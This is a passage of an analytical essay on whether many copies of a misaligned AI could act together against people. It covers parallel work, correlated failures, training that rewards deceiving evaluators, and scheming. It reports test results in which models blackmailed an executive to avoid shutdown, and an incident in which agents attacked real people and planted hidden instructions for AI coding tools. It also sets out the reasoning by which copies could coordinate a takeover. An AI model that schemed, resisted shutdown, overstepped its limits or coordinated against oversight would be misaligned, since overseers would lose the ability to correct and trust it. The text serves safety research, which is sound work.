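A developer that goes from 100,000 copies to a million may not get ten times as much done. The argument's second premise is about capacity, meaning how much useful work the copies finish in a given time, and that depends on how well the work can be divided among them. A million copies would get nearly a million times as much done as one copy on some jobs, and hardly any more on others.

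### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Suppose a company wants to check 10,000 programs for a known kind of bug, and each check takes one copy an hour. Ten thousand copies can finish in an hour, because no check depends on the results of another. If the company instead has to find one obscure fault, and doing so takes 50 steps, each of which depends on the one before, only faster copies will shorten the work.

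Most jobs combine both kinds of work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most time that extra workers can save. If N copies can split a share p of a job evenly but must do the rest in order, they finish S times sooner than one copy would:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If copies can split 95% of a job, 100 of them finish it about 17 times as fast as one. A million finish it about 20 times as fast, which is the limit however many copies are added. Making each copy faster raises that limit because it also shortens the 5% they can't split. If every copy works ten times as fast, a million finish the job about 200 times as fast as one copy at the original speed.

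*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested whether the law holds for teams of AI agents and found that it set a clear upper bound on their gains. Jobs made of independent parts sped up most. Jobs with mixed dependencies sped up less, and jobs whose steps had to be done in order gained almost nothing.

### Why doubling the researchers may not double the ideas

Even when work looks easy to divide, workers can get less done than expected if they end up doing the same thing. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, applies this point to research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an essay summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

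If a country doubles all the labour, machines, land and other inputs it uses to produce goods, it can at least double its output, because it can do everything it did before twice over. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. A second team might repeat the first team's work, and two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one, since any number of people can use the same idea. Extra researchers help only as far as they can find different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

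Economists' usual models of research, such as the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), do allow for diminishing returns. A common form is

g = c × R^λ / A^β,

where g is the growth rate of technology, R is the amount of research effort, and A is the level that technology has already reached. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41%, however many there already are. With enough researchers, technology could therefore advance at any speed.

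Trammell gives the example of a factory trying to make robots more cheaply. He finds it implausible that any number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology", a term he applies to anything that helps people or machines divide, coordinate and recombine research, including Anthropic's agent teams.

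If P is the amount of research effort that this technology can put to use, then his change to the model is to replace R with

effective research = min(R, P).

Extra researchers help in the usual way up to P, but beyond that they add nothing until the technology for using them improves. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, we can learn little about the level of P from historical data on human research, and a developer that can multiply its researchers quickly could reach it.

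His main condition compares how fast P and R grow. When AI does all the AI research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let more AI researchers run, so R grows in proportion to A. In the usual model, progress then keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β, and this still holds if P grows at least as fast as R. If P grows more slowly, as A^φ with φ below 1, acceleration requires λφ to be greater than β, and any acceleration is weaker. If λφ equals β, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot make it keep rising.

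Trammell rejects the objection that a developer with enough chips could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because a model with 10 trillion parameters, even at one bit each, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far more than anyone could store. A more serious objection is that copies should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new ones can start with identical weights and contexts and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell accepts that this could cause a large one-time jump in P, though not an infinite one.

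The argument from numbers depends more on the size of that jump than on the long-run growth of P, because the copies only need to rival a large human institution. The ceiling could be well above that, though Trammell doesn't estimate it. He also lists other ways automation could speed up research, such as each copy becoming more intelligent. Copies also don't leave to found competing companies.

His argument also covers only the production of new ideas. Much of the work in large institutions is closer to ordinary production, such as answering customers, processing claims and maintaining software for thousands of separate clients. Here, a second worker doing the same thing for a different client is worth as much as the first.

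### What a million copies would be worth

To see how much the returns matter, suppose the output of N copies working on one problem grows as a power of N. The table gives output as a multiple of what a single copy could do.

| Output grows as | 100 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| N^0.8 | 40 | 63,000 |
| N^0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| N^0.3 | 4 | 63 |

At an exponent of 0.5, multiplying the number of copies by 10,000 multiplies the developer's output on a single problem by only 100. But if the developer divides its million copies into 10,000 teams of 100 and gives each team a different problem of equal value, each team produces 10 units, for a total of 100,000. The population can therefore still be very productive despite low returns on a single problem, as long as there are enough separate problems worth solving.

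The exponent also affects whether a developer should prefer many copies or fast ones. At 0.5, making every copy ten times faster increases output as much as running 100 times as many copies. In Dean's example, the fastest arrangement had 440 times fewer copies than the slowest, each working 30 times faster. With an exponent of 0.5, the faster group gets about 40% more done on a single problem. The larger group does better if the exponent is above about 0.56.

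Human organisations also lose output to poor coordination. If their output scales with headcount by the same exponent, a million copies at human speed would match a million equally skilled people, whatever the exponent is. The copies could then get more done by working longer hours and thinking faster. It would be misleading to discount the copies' output for poor coordination but not the people's.

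### What studies of agent teams have found

No study has measured the exponent for a large population of human-level systems. Existing experiments mostly use small teams and weaker models, and their results vary widely by task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in teams of up to four agents, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. There were four team structures: agents worked independently and a program joined up their answers; an orchestrator assigned the work; agents debated with one another; or an orchestrator was combined with some direct contact between agents. The table compares the best and worst team structures with a single agent.

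| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks tested, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average hides important differences between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make an object in three turns by looking up the recipe, laying out the materials and crafting it. Some teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even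 though looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They sorted the errors using an earlier taxonomy, which groups 14 ways agent teams fail into badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking.

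The experiment was a severe test of teams, so these poor results may understate what large populations can do. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each agent in a team of four could do less reasoning. A developer with spare chips can give every new copy a full budget. The models also had no training for teamwork.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes copies of one model trained to work as a team. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents have the same weights, and they communicate through a message board and shared files. During training, every agent received credit for the team's joint result, under a time limit that rewarded working in parallel. The full team scored 39.0% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the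 same model working alone. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 points on average over all 16, but did not help on coding. Two models without this training scored lower on 12 of the 16 when they used the same team software.

Most of the improvement came from doing more computation. When the researchers let the single agent write as many tokens as the whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. The team's advantage was speed, since the researchers calculated that it reached similar scores about three times sooner than the single agent. A threefold speedup from nine agents is consistent with speed growing as the square root of the number of agents, but one team size isn't enough to establish this as a rule.

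Adding agents can also make a team less effective. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams whose members all run on one model, and found that performance rose to a peak and then fell as the team grew. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents. The accuracy of one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, on logical reasoning fell by 27% as the team went from one agent to eight. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at a size of about eight. Beyond that size, coordination overhead dominated.

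*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that lost nothing by helping one another. When the number of agents doubled from 10 to 20, GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95.1% to 30.3%, and o3's from 44.6% to 18.4%. The paper attributes the fall to more complex planning, because each agent has more possible partners and actions to consider.

These peaks are specific to particular models and ways of organising them, so they don't set a general limit on team size. The clearest evidence comes from September 2026, when OpenAI put an unreleased model to work on several famous unsolved problems in mathematics. It divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate. The group that produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had about 10,000 agents working at once. According to figures the software developer Simon Willison quotes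 from the company, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that software could check.

At the rate of human thought that Epoch AI assumes, 130 billion tokens is about 2,200 working years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The case shows that very large teams can do something valuable, at least when software can check the result. It is much weaker evidence about how much adding agents helps, because OpenAI did not report what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved with the same model. The case was also unusually favourable, because OpenAI started after hearing rumours that two of these problems had already been solved, which gave it some reason to think that they could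 be.

### Whether clones think too much alike

Some critics of the argument from numbers say that copies of one model lack the variety of a human team, so adding more copies produces more of the same ideas. Trammell agrees that this is currently a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

Similarity between copies can limit how much accuracy they gain by averaging their estimates. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging N copies' estimates is as accurate as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies' estimates are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a more flexible way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent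 evidence. Depending on the team, that number can reach a fixed limit or keep rising as the team grows.

Letting the copies talk to one another may reduce their variety further. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs on tasks such as medical questions, coding and finance. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Agents agreed too early or ignored dissent, and some groups suppressed a correct answer that a minority had given. Because the study examined only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often teams fail.

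The usual reply is that copies don't have to do identical work. Their developer can give them different tasks, information and instructions, and they can share what they learn. The Avalon team is good evidence for this, because its members had the same weights and differed only in their roles, tools and accumulated context. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising AI researchers on problems that included writing faster code for AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote code that ran with 1.9 to 27.5% less delay than code from agents that explored independently. They also beat agents that shared experience without specialised roles, by 1.3 to 33.9%.

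Sharing information is not enough by itself to keep agents from duplicating work, as a case in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) shows. Four agents were improving a piece of software and could see one another's notes and completed attempts. Two of them independently chose the same next step because one had read the log before the other submitted its work and did not check again. That agent then posted a note claiming that line of work so that others would not repeat it, but a second overlap happened anyway. The paper proposes an advisor that assigns directions in advance, which should prevent much of this.

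Some repetition comes from each agent's own history. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four discovery tasks. Their average best score was 21% higher on a programming-contest problem. They gained nothing on research into training a small language model, a task close to one that Trammell suggests for measuring the limits of parallel research. Progress usually slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team whose agents periodically forgot their sessions finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents.

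Giving copies different contexts can therefore prevent much of the duplication, but it can't easily supply knowledge or judgement that the weights lack. This matters less when good answers are easy to recognise. If software can check a proof or a program, only one of a million attempts needs to succeed, and the failures can be discarded. It is harder to tell which research direction is promising, and a million copies with the same bias may all recommend the same bad one. Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning (training that continues while a model is in use) to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. This is plausible, but it would take deliberate investment.

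### Bottlenecks outside computing

Even perfectly organised copies would have to wait for tasks they can't speed up. Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose a project's tasks all have to happen in order, and AI does the work that used to take 90% of the time. The project finishes about nine times sooner if AI works 100 times as fast as people, and about ten times sooner if it works a million times as fast. Speeding up the remaining tasks soon matters more than adding copies or making them faster.

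Many of those tasks are physical experiments. Cells take time to grow and materials take time to wear out. Even AI research, which happens on computers, includes long training runs in which each computation must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but Trammell notes that only technological advances such as faster chips would shorten each run. Manufacturing also adds delays, because a better design for a factory or a robot has no effect until somebody builds it.

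Other delays come from institutions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approval for work on people and animals, biosafety approval for pathogens, and legal agreements over data and materials, all of which can take many months. Training scientists takes years, and revising a paper for publication can too. Governments and universities could shorten some of these delays, and copies pursuing an unauthorised aim would not apply for approval. But those copies would still need experiments to work and factories to exist. A large population of copies would therefore gain capacity in software, mathematics and finance well before it gained as much in biology or manufacturing.

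A sudden new workforce also needs managing. If people took ten minutes to brief each copy and ten minutes to review its work, and each copy finished one task a day, one full-time manager could handle 24 copies. A million copies would then need about 42,000 managers. Few companies could recruit and train that many quickly, or think of a million tasks a day worth assigning. Copies could instead manage other copies, as the Avalon system does with its chief executive. On one set of long tasks, Avalon's teams initially progressed more slowly than a single agent because they had to hire and plan, but the researchers calculated that the teams overtook it after about 25 minutes. A developer could put far more copies to work this way, but its employees would know much less about what each one was doing.

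## Whether the copies would share the same misalignment

The argument's third premise is that the copies share a misalignment, meaning that a large part of the population has the same unintended aim. A developer running a million copies will almost certainly have some that misbehave, because even rare events happen often at that scale, but a few such copies are not enough to make the premise true.

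### Independent failures and a shared fault

Suppose a developer runs a million copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving. If the failures are independent, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't affect the chance of another's, about 1,000 copies will misbehave. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so the number will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. If the failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.9% chance that no copy misbehaves and a 0.1% chance that all million do.

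The average number of hostile copies is 1,000 whether the copies fail independently or share a fault, but the danger is very different. If it took 10,000 hostile copies to defeat the developer's security, independent failures would practically never produce enough. A shared fault would make all million copies hostile, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Independent failures also leave about 999,000 sound copies that can watch the others. If a second copy checks each copy's work, both fail only about once in a million times when their failures are independent, but with a shared fault the checker fails whenever the worker does.

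Partial correlation matters too. If any two copies' failures have a correlation of ρ, and each copy fails with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of failures among N copies is

√(N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

For the million copies above, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,200. In a team of ten, the same correlation would make almost no difference.

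If failures are independent, the figure of 1 in 1,000 is a frequency that the developer can measure, and a test of 3,000 copies has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If failures are perfectly correlated, the figure is the probability that training went wrong, and testing 3,000 copies in the same way is no more informative than testing one. However, a developer that finds the fault in one copy has then found it in all of them and can withdraw or retrain a single set of weights. The tests will miss the fault if it appears only in circumstances they don't cover.

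Real copies of a language model fit neither case exactly. Given the same text, they all have the same probability of producing any particular response. They behave differently because they work from different texts and choose each token partly at random. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it meets a certain situation, which comes up in 1 in 1,000 tasks. Every copy has the fault, but the failures look independent because the copies meet the situation at different times. If something put all the copies in that situation at once, such as a news story they all read, they would all fail together. A low, steady rate of incidents therefore doesn't rule out a shared fault.

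### Forecasting failures too rare for tests to show

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release it to users who send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate from a small test what will happen at that scale. A query that has only received harmless answers may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and measure it by sampling many answers to the same query or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular answer.

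Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the worst a developer should expect to see among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to rise with n in a regular way:

−ln Q(n) ≈ K × n^(−c),

where K and c are positive constants that they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

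For example, suppose the worst of 100 test queries gets a harmful answer once in 10^4 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 gets one in every 10^3 attempts. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. By the formula, it falls by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25 for 10,000 queries, 1.69 for 100,000 and 1.27 for a million. The worst of a million queries would therefore get a harmful answer about 5% of the time, even though the developer may not have seen any in testing.

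A developer may care more about the chance of at least one harmful answer across all n queries. If p₁, p₂ and so on are their elicitation probabilities, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million independent queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, so the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous.

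The researchers first tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. To test the method on misaligned actions, they then had a model write 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job) covering different fields and personalities. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, keep it from being shut down, or move its weights elsewhere.

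Jones and colleagues could forecast how many prompts in the full set would make the model choose the misaligned option, even when no prompt in the test sample had done so. In these cases, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while a simpler method that extrapolates from typical prompts was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

The researchers never forecast for a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the test. A million copies each doing a hundred tasks a day would do 100 million tasks daily, 100,000 times as many as a test of 1,000. More seriously, the method assumes that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test. A news story that changes every copy's context at once would violate that assumption, and so would a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice answers may not match what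 a model does in open-ended work. The method is therefore useful for predicting scattered failures, but it can't rule out a shared fault that appears only in new circumstances.

### Why training might instil a common unintended aim

Training fixes the weights before anybody makes copies, so every copy starts with whatever aim training has instilled. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) explains why that aim would be unintended, using a story about an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex. Alex practises a wide range of difficult tasks, and human evaluators and automatic checks reward it for good results. To do these tasks well, Alex needs to understand the world thoroughly, including that it is a model in training and what its evaluators like to see.

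The evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so Alex can earn more reward by agreeing with their false beliefs or hiding flaws they would miss. A model that does this scores higher than one that is always honest, so training favours what Cotra calls playing the training game, which means doing whatever earns reward, including looking safe. More thoughtful evaluators would change which deceptions earn reward, but she doubted that they could remove every opportunity. Even if they did, honesty would only earn as much reward as playing the game.

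Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies make so many changes so quickly that Magma's staff can no longer judge individual decisions and have to reward them for crude signs of success, such as rising profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of the reward system than by pleasing people. Training might instead have given Alex a jumble of other motives, but Cotra thought most of those would also be easier to satisfy without humans in charge. If an early attempt to seize control failed and Magma punished it, Alex would learn to wait for a better opportunity.

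She also considered whether Alex might want to help people, a motive that training could encourage early on. But a benevolent Alex would still have to deceive its evaluators to get the best scores. It would therefore end up behaving like a model with many other possible motives, and good test results would be no reason to think it was benevolent. She also did not expect moral scruples to be enough to prevent a rebellion, because humans under the near-total control of others who didn't share their values could rebel without being psychopaths.

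Cotra concluded that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training scales up far enough, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She adopted the first and third to simplify the argument, without claiming that they are true. The argument is more convincing about the incentives in training than about the goals a model trained this way would have. A model that sometimes flattered its evaluators may have learned many separate habits of flattery without forming a plan to control its own rewards.

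*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examined the narrower possibility of scheming, in which a model seeks reward in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and comes from standard training on long real-world tasks. His main reason was that almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well until it could safely stop, whereas far fewer goals would make it behave well without such a plan.

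He also gave reasons for doubt. Training keeps adjusting a model even while it schemes, so scheming may fail to protect its goal. The chance of eventually gaining power may be too small to justify the effort. Schemers must also reason about their long-term plans, which may lower their scores, and developers could deliberately increase that disadvantage. Before a model understands its situation well enough to scheme, training also penalises any goal that makes it sacrifice reward.

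The 25% is the probability that training produces a schemer, not the share of copies that would scheme. If the model is a schemer, every copy would start out as one. This resembles the perfectly correlated case above, with a probability 250 times as high. The estimate leaves out some dangerous models, because Carlsmith allows that a model interested only in reward might fake good behaviour, or even attempt a takeover, to get it.

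Carlsmith expects some similarity even between models with different weights. A model's values would probably be closer to those of its successor, or of another company's similarly trained model, than to a human's. Adapting an existing model is also much cheaper than training a new one, so many of the specialised systems in use could descend from the same few models. But he also thinks that different training might make AI systems' motives differ more than people's do.

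### Why the same weights might not mean the same aim

All copies have the same weights, but each copy's behavior also depends on its context. In the multiple-choice tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same questions differently depending on its system prompt. A model can act as a ruthless negotiator in one conversation and a patient tutor in another, and there may be no single aim behind both roles. If a copy's aims come mostly from its instructions, a million copies with different instructions will have many aims. In that case, the third premise holds only if some unintended aim persists through all the roles.

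Copies can also have the same kind of aim without wanting the same outcome. If two copies each want a high score on their own task, neither has a reason to help the other. For this reason Carlsmith worried less about models that care only about reward within an episode (roughly, the stretch of work that training scores as a unit) than about schemers with goals beyond it. Cotra's story suggests a partial reply, since every such copy might expect a higher score if people no longer controlled the scoring. The copies would then share the goal of ending that control, although they might share no other goal afterwards.

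Fine-tuning could make the copies vary even more. A copy fine-tuned for chip design may acquire different aims from one fine-tuned for customer service, even though both started from the same weights. The difference would presumably depend on how much the fine-tuning changes each copy. If the general model already has a settled aim, a small amount of fine-tuning may add skills without changing that aim.

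The most direct objection is that a model may learn to be honest and helpful because developers reward that behaviour in a huge variety of situations. Cotra found several versions of this argument unconvincing. She thought it risky to assume that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model would still make it honest if deception consistently brought more reward. But if evaluators are hard to fool, deception may bring only slightly more reward, and the effort of planning it could cancel out the gain.

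Another version of the objection applies specifically to human-level systems. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard for a model to resist training without its developers noticing, and that a human-level model probably can't do it. Developers can also study a single copy at normal speed before they run very many, and a single copy is no more able to seize power than one person is. They would not have this advantage with a superintelligence. The advantage is smaller if the model has learned to recognise tests, because it could then pass them by behaving well whenever it might be in one.

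These disagreements are hard to settle by watching models improve. Cotra pointed out that if developers train out each bad behaviour they find and similar ones stop appearing, an optimist will conclude that training works, but the same pattern would appear if the model were learning to anticipate the tests.

### What tests of recent models have found

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies for what it called agentic misalignment by giving them control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are not estimates of how often models would resort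 to blackmail in ordinary use.

The 96% is striking evidence of correlation, because nearly all the copies did the same harmful thing when Anthropic repeatedly put the same weights in the same situation. Context also made a large difference. In a version where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Good behaviour in tests may therefore not be a reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere. But each copy was dealing with a threat to itself in its own scenario, and the experiment didn't examine whether the copies would pursue a common aim once the threat was gone.

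Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through two cybersecurity challenges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block misuse of its hacking abilities, took the other two in a single run.

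According to Scientific American, the agents' actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted a software project's maintainer, who rejected the code it offered. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. The technical paper that Willison quotes describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

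Agents overstepped their limits in 8% of the runs, but that figure is a poor guide to any single model. Nine of the ten runs in which this happened involved Mythos 5, and five other models never did it. This concentration suggests that the tendency came from Mythos 5's training, although the number of incidents is small and a model that attempted more runs would have had more opportunities to overstep. If the tendency did come from training, copies of Mythos 5 share a fault in the sense defined earlier, and a developer that gave thousands of them similar challenges should expect many similar incidents.

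A shared tendency still falls well short of a shared lasting aim. The agents had a challenge to solve and may have seen attacking outsiders as a way to solve it. Better evidence of a lasting aim would be copies on unrelated tasks all working towards the same end, even when this made them do worse at those tasks, or copies helping one another with no benefit to their own work. Neither set of tests checked for this. The AISI incident may even be slight evidence against the most patient kind of scheming in these models, since a careful schemer would have little reason to attract attention by attacking strangers from within a government test. But the models may also have been scheming badly.

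### Copying a person a billion times

If the copies share an aim, their number and speed magnify its effects, whatever the aim is. Two thought experiments about people illustrate this.

Suppose somebody scans a random person's brain and runs a billion copies of it at 1,000 times human speed. The copies' owners put them to work throughout the economy and keep adjusting them to be more capable. After a few years the copies run nearly everything, and could take control if they wanted to. We couldn't safely assume that they wouldn't. The original person need not be cruel, since groups with overwhelming power over others have often treated them terribly, and most members of those groups were presumably ordinary people. The copies would also have a strong motive to take control, because their owners decide what work they do and how their minds change.

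This story may be too pessimistic. Copies that powerful could leave everyone else alone while giving up almost nothing, and the adjustments might make them content with their work. Much of the danger also comes from enslaving a person who already cares about freedom, and an AI system may not have that concern. On the other hand, a random person at least grew up among humans. Someone from a distant culture thousands of years ago would be a riskier choice, and an intelligent animal with a different evolutionary history would be riskier still.

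*The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes a hypothetical in which billions of copies of some of its author's friends, chosen for their ability and benevolence, run at 100 times human speed. Together they could soon outdo humanity in science, industry and war, but the author thinks they would probably not kill everyone. To keep their values from drifting, they could switch off each copy after 20 years of its own experience and keep most of the population less than a year old. An older copy would then always have a colleague nearby who closely resembled the original person.

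The essay then replaces the friends with AI systems that are about as capable and decent, and argues that a collective of these would probably not kill everyone either, because other copies could notice and stop one that went wrong. It acknowledges that AI systems have stranger weaknesses than people do. For example, a single misleading input could corrupt every copy, so the essay suggests giving the copies slightly different filters to limit the damage. These safeguards would help with independent failures and with failures that depend on an input's exact wording. They wouldn't help if the copies had all acquired the same bad aim in training, a case the essay excludes by assuming the AI systems are decent.

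A commenter on the essay objected that a civilisation of human-level systems differs in many ways from a single system, and that it might build a more powerful, misaligned AI, just as humans seem likely to do. The author agreed that relying on such a collective would be deeply irresponsible, and claimed only that doing so was less than 90% likely to end in disaster if the population was founded on good character.

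The friends and the random person have much the same advantages in number and speed, so the expected outcomes differ mainly because of who was copied. An ordinary population of a billion would include people who object, defect or warn outsiders, but a population of copies may have far fewer of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run one to three of their smartest models in a million copies, about ten minds would get to decide almost everything. He was describing a world in which AI systems run the economy without needing people, but the arithmetic applies to human-level copies too.

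Using several models instead of one would make it less likely that every copy is misaligned, but more likely that some are. With a single model and Carlsmith's estimate, there is a 25% chance that every copy is a schemer. If ten models each had an independent 25% chance, the probability that all ten were schemers would be about one in a million, but the probability that at least one was would be 94%. Similar training methods would make the models more likely to succeed or fail together, so the first of these figures is too low and the second too high. A misaligned model with a tenth of the world's copies could still have a million or more of them.

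## Whether the copies could act together

The argument's fourth premise is that the copies can act together. A million copies with the same unintended aim would pose little threat if each pursued it alone. Sharing an aim doesn't mean the copies can communicate, and neither a shared aim nor communication guarantees that they will act together when doing so is risky. The premise is therefore not obvious, although people sometimes treat it that way on the grounds that copies with the same weights are in effect a single agent.

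### Sharing an aim and taking a risk

The workers in a factory may all want higher pay and complain about it to one another every day, yet never strike, because anyone who walks out alone loses their job. Hostile copies would face much the same problem. Suppose that an attempted takeover succeeds only if enough copies join, and that the developer deletes or retrains any copy that joins a failed attempt. Let q be a copy's estimate of the probability that enough others will join, G what it gains if the attempt succeeds, and L what it loses if the attempt fails. Joining is worthwhile only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

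q > L / (G + L).

If the loss from a failed attempt is nine times as large as the gain from a successful one, a copy must be 90% sure that the others will join for the attempt to be worthwhile. A copy that doesn't care about its own survival has less to lose, but a failed attempt would still warn people and set back whatever the copy was trying to achieve.

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to mostly behave while their numbers grow, apart from scattered incidents that don't stop people using AI. He compares them to a population on the edge of civil war, which avoids doomed attacks on its government but starts fighting quickly once it sees a chance to win together. He says little about how the systems would agree on when to act, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

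Copies would probably have little trouble finding a way to communicate, since developers already give teams of agents message boards and shared files. Open communication would let them plan, assign roles and reassure one another that enough copies will join. But people could read the messages, and a copy couldn't be sure that a message came from another copy rather than from a developer running a test.

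### Coordinating without a message

Copies might avoid these problems if each can predict what the others will do. The standard illustration is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, at the same time, without communicating. Suppose two copies of a model play it, and each can either help the other or look after itself. The table shows how many points one copy gets.

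| | The other copy helps | The other copy looks after itself |
|---|---|---|
| This copy helps | 3 | 0 |
| This copy looks after itself | 5 | 1 |

A copy gets more points by looking after itself, whatever the other copy does. But if both reason that way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they could have had by cooperating.

Now suppose each copy knows the other has the same weights and is reading the same text. The two copies will probably reach the same conclusion. If they always choose alike, the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, so helping is better. More generally, let r be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as this one. A copy that helps gets 3r points on average, and one that looks after itself gets r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Helping is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

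Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so each copy should help. Only an action's effects matter in causal decision theory, and one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's, so each should look after itself. A model might have learned to reason in either way, or in neither consistently, so what duplicates would do depends partly on their training.

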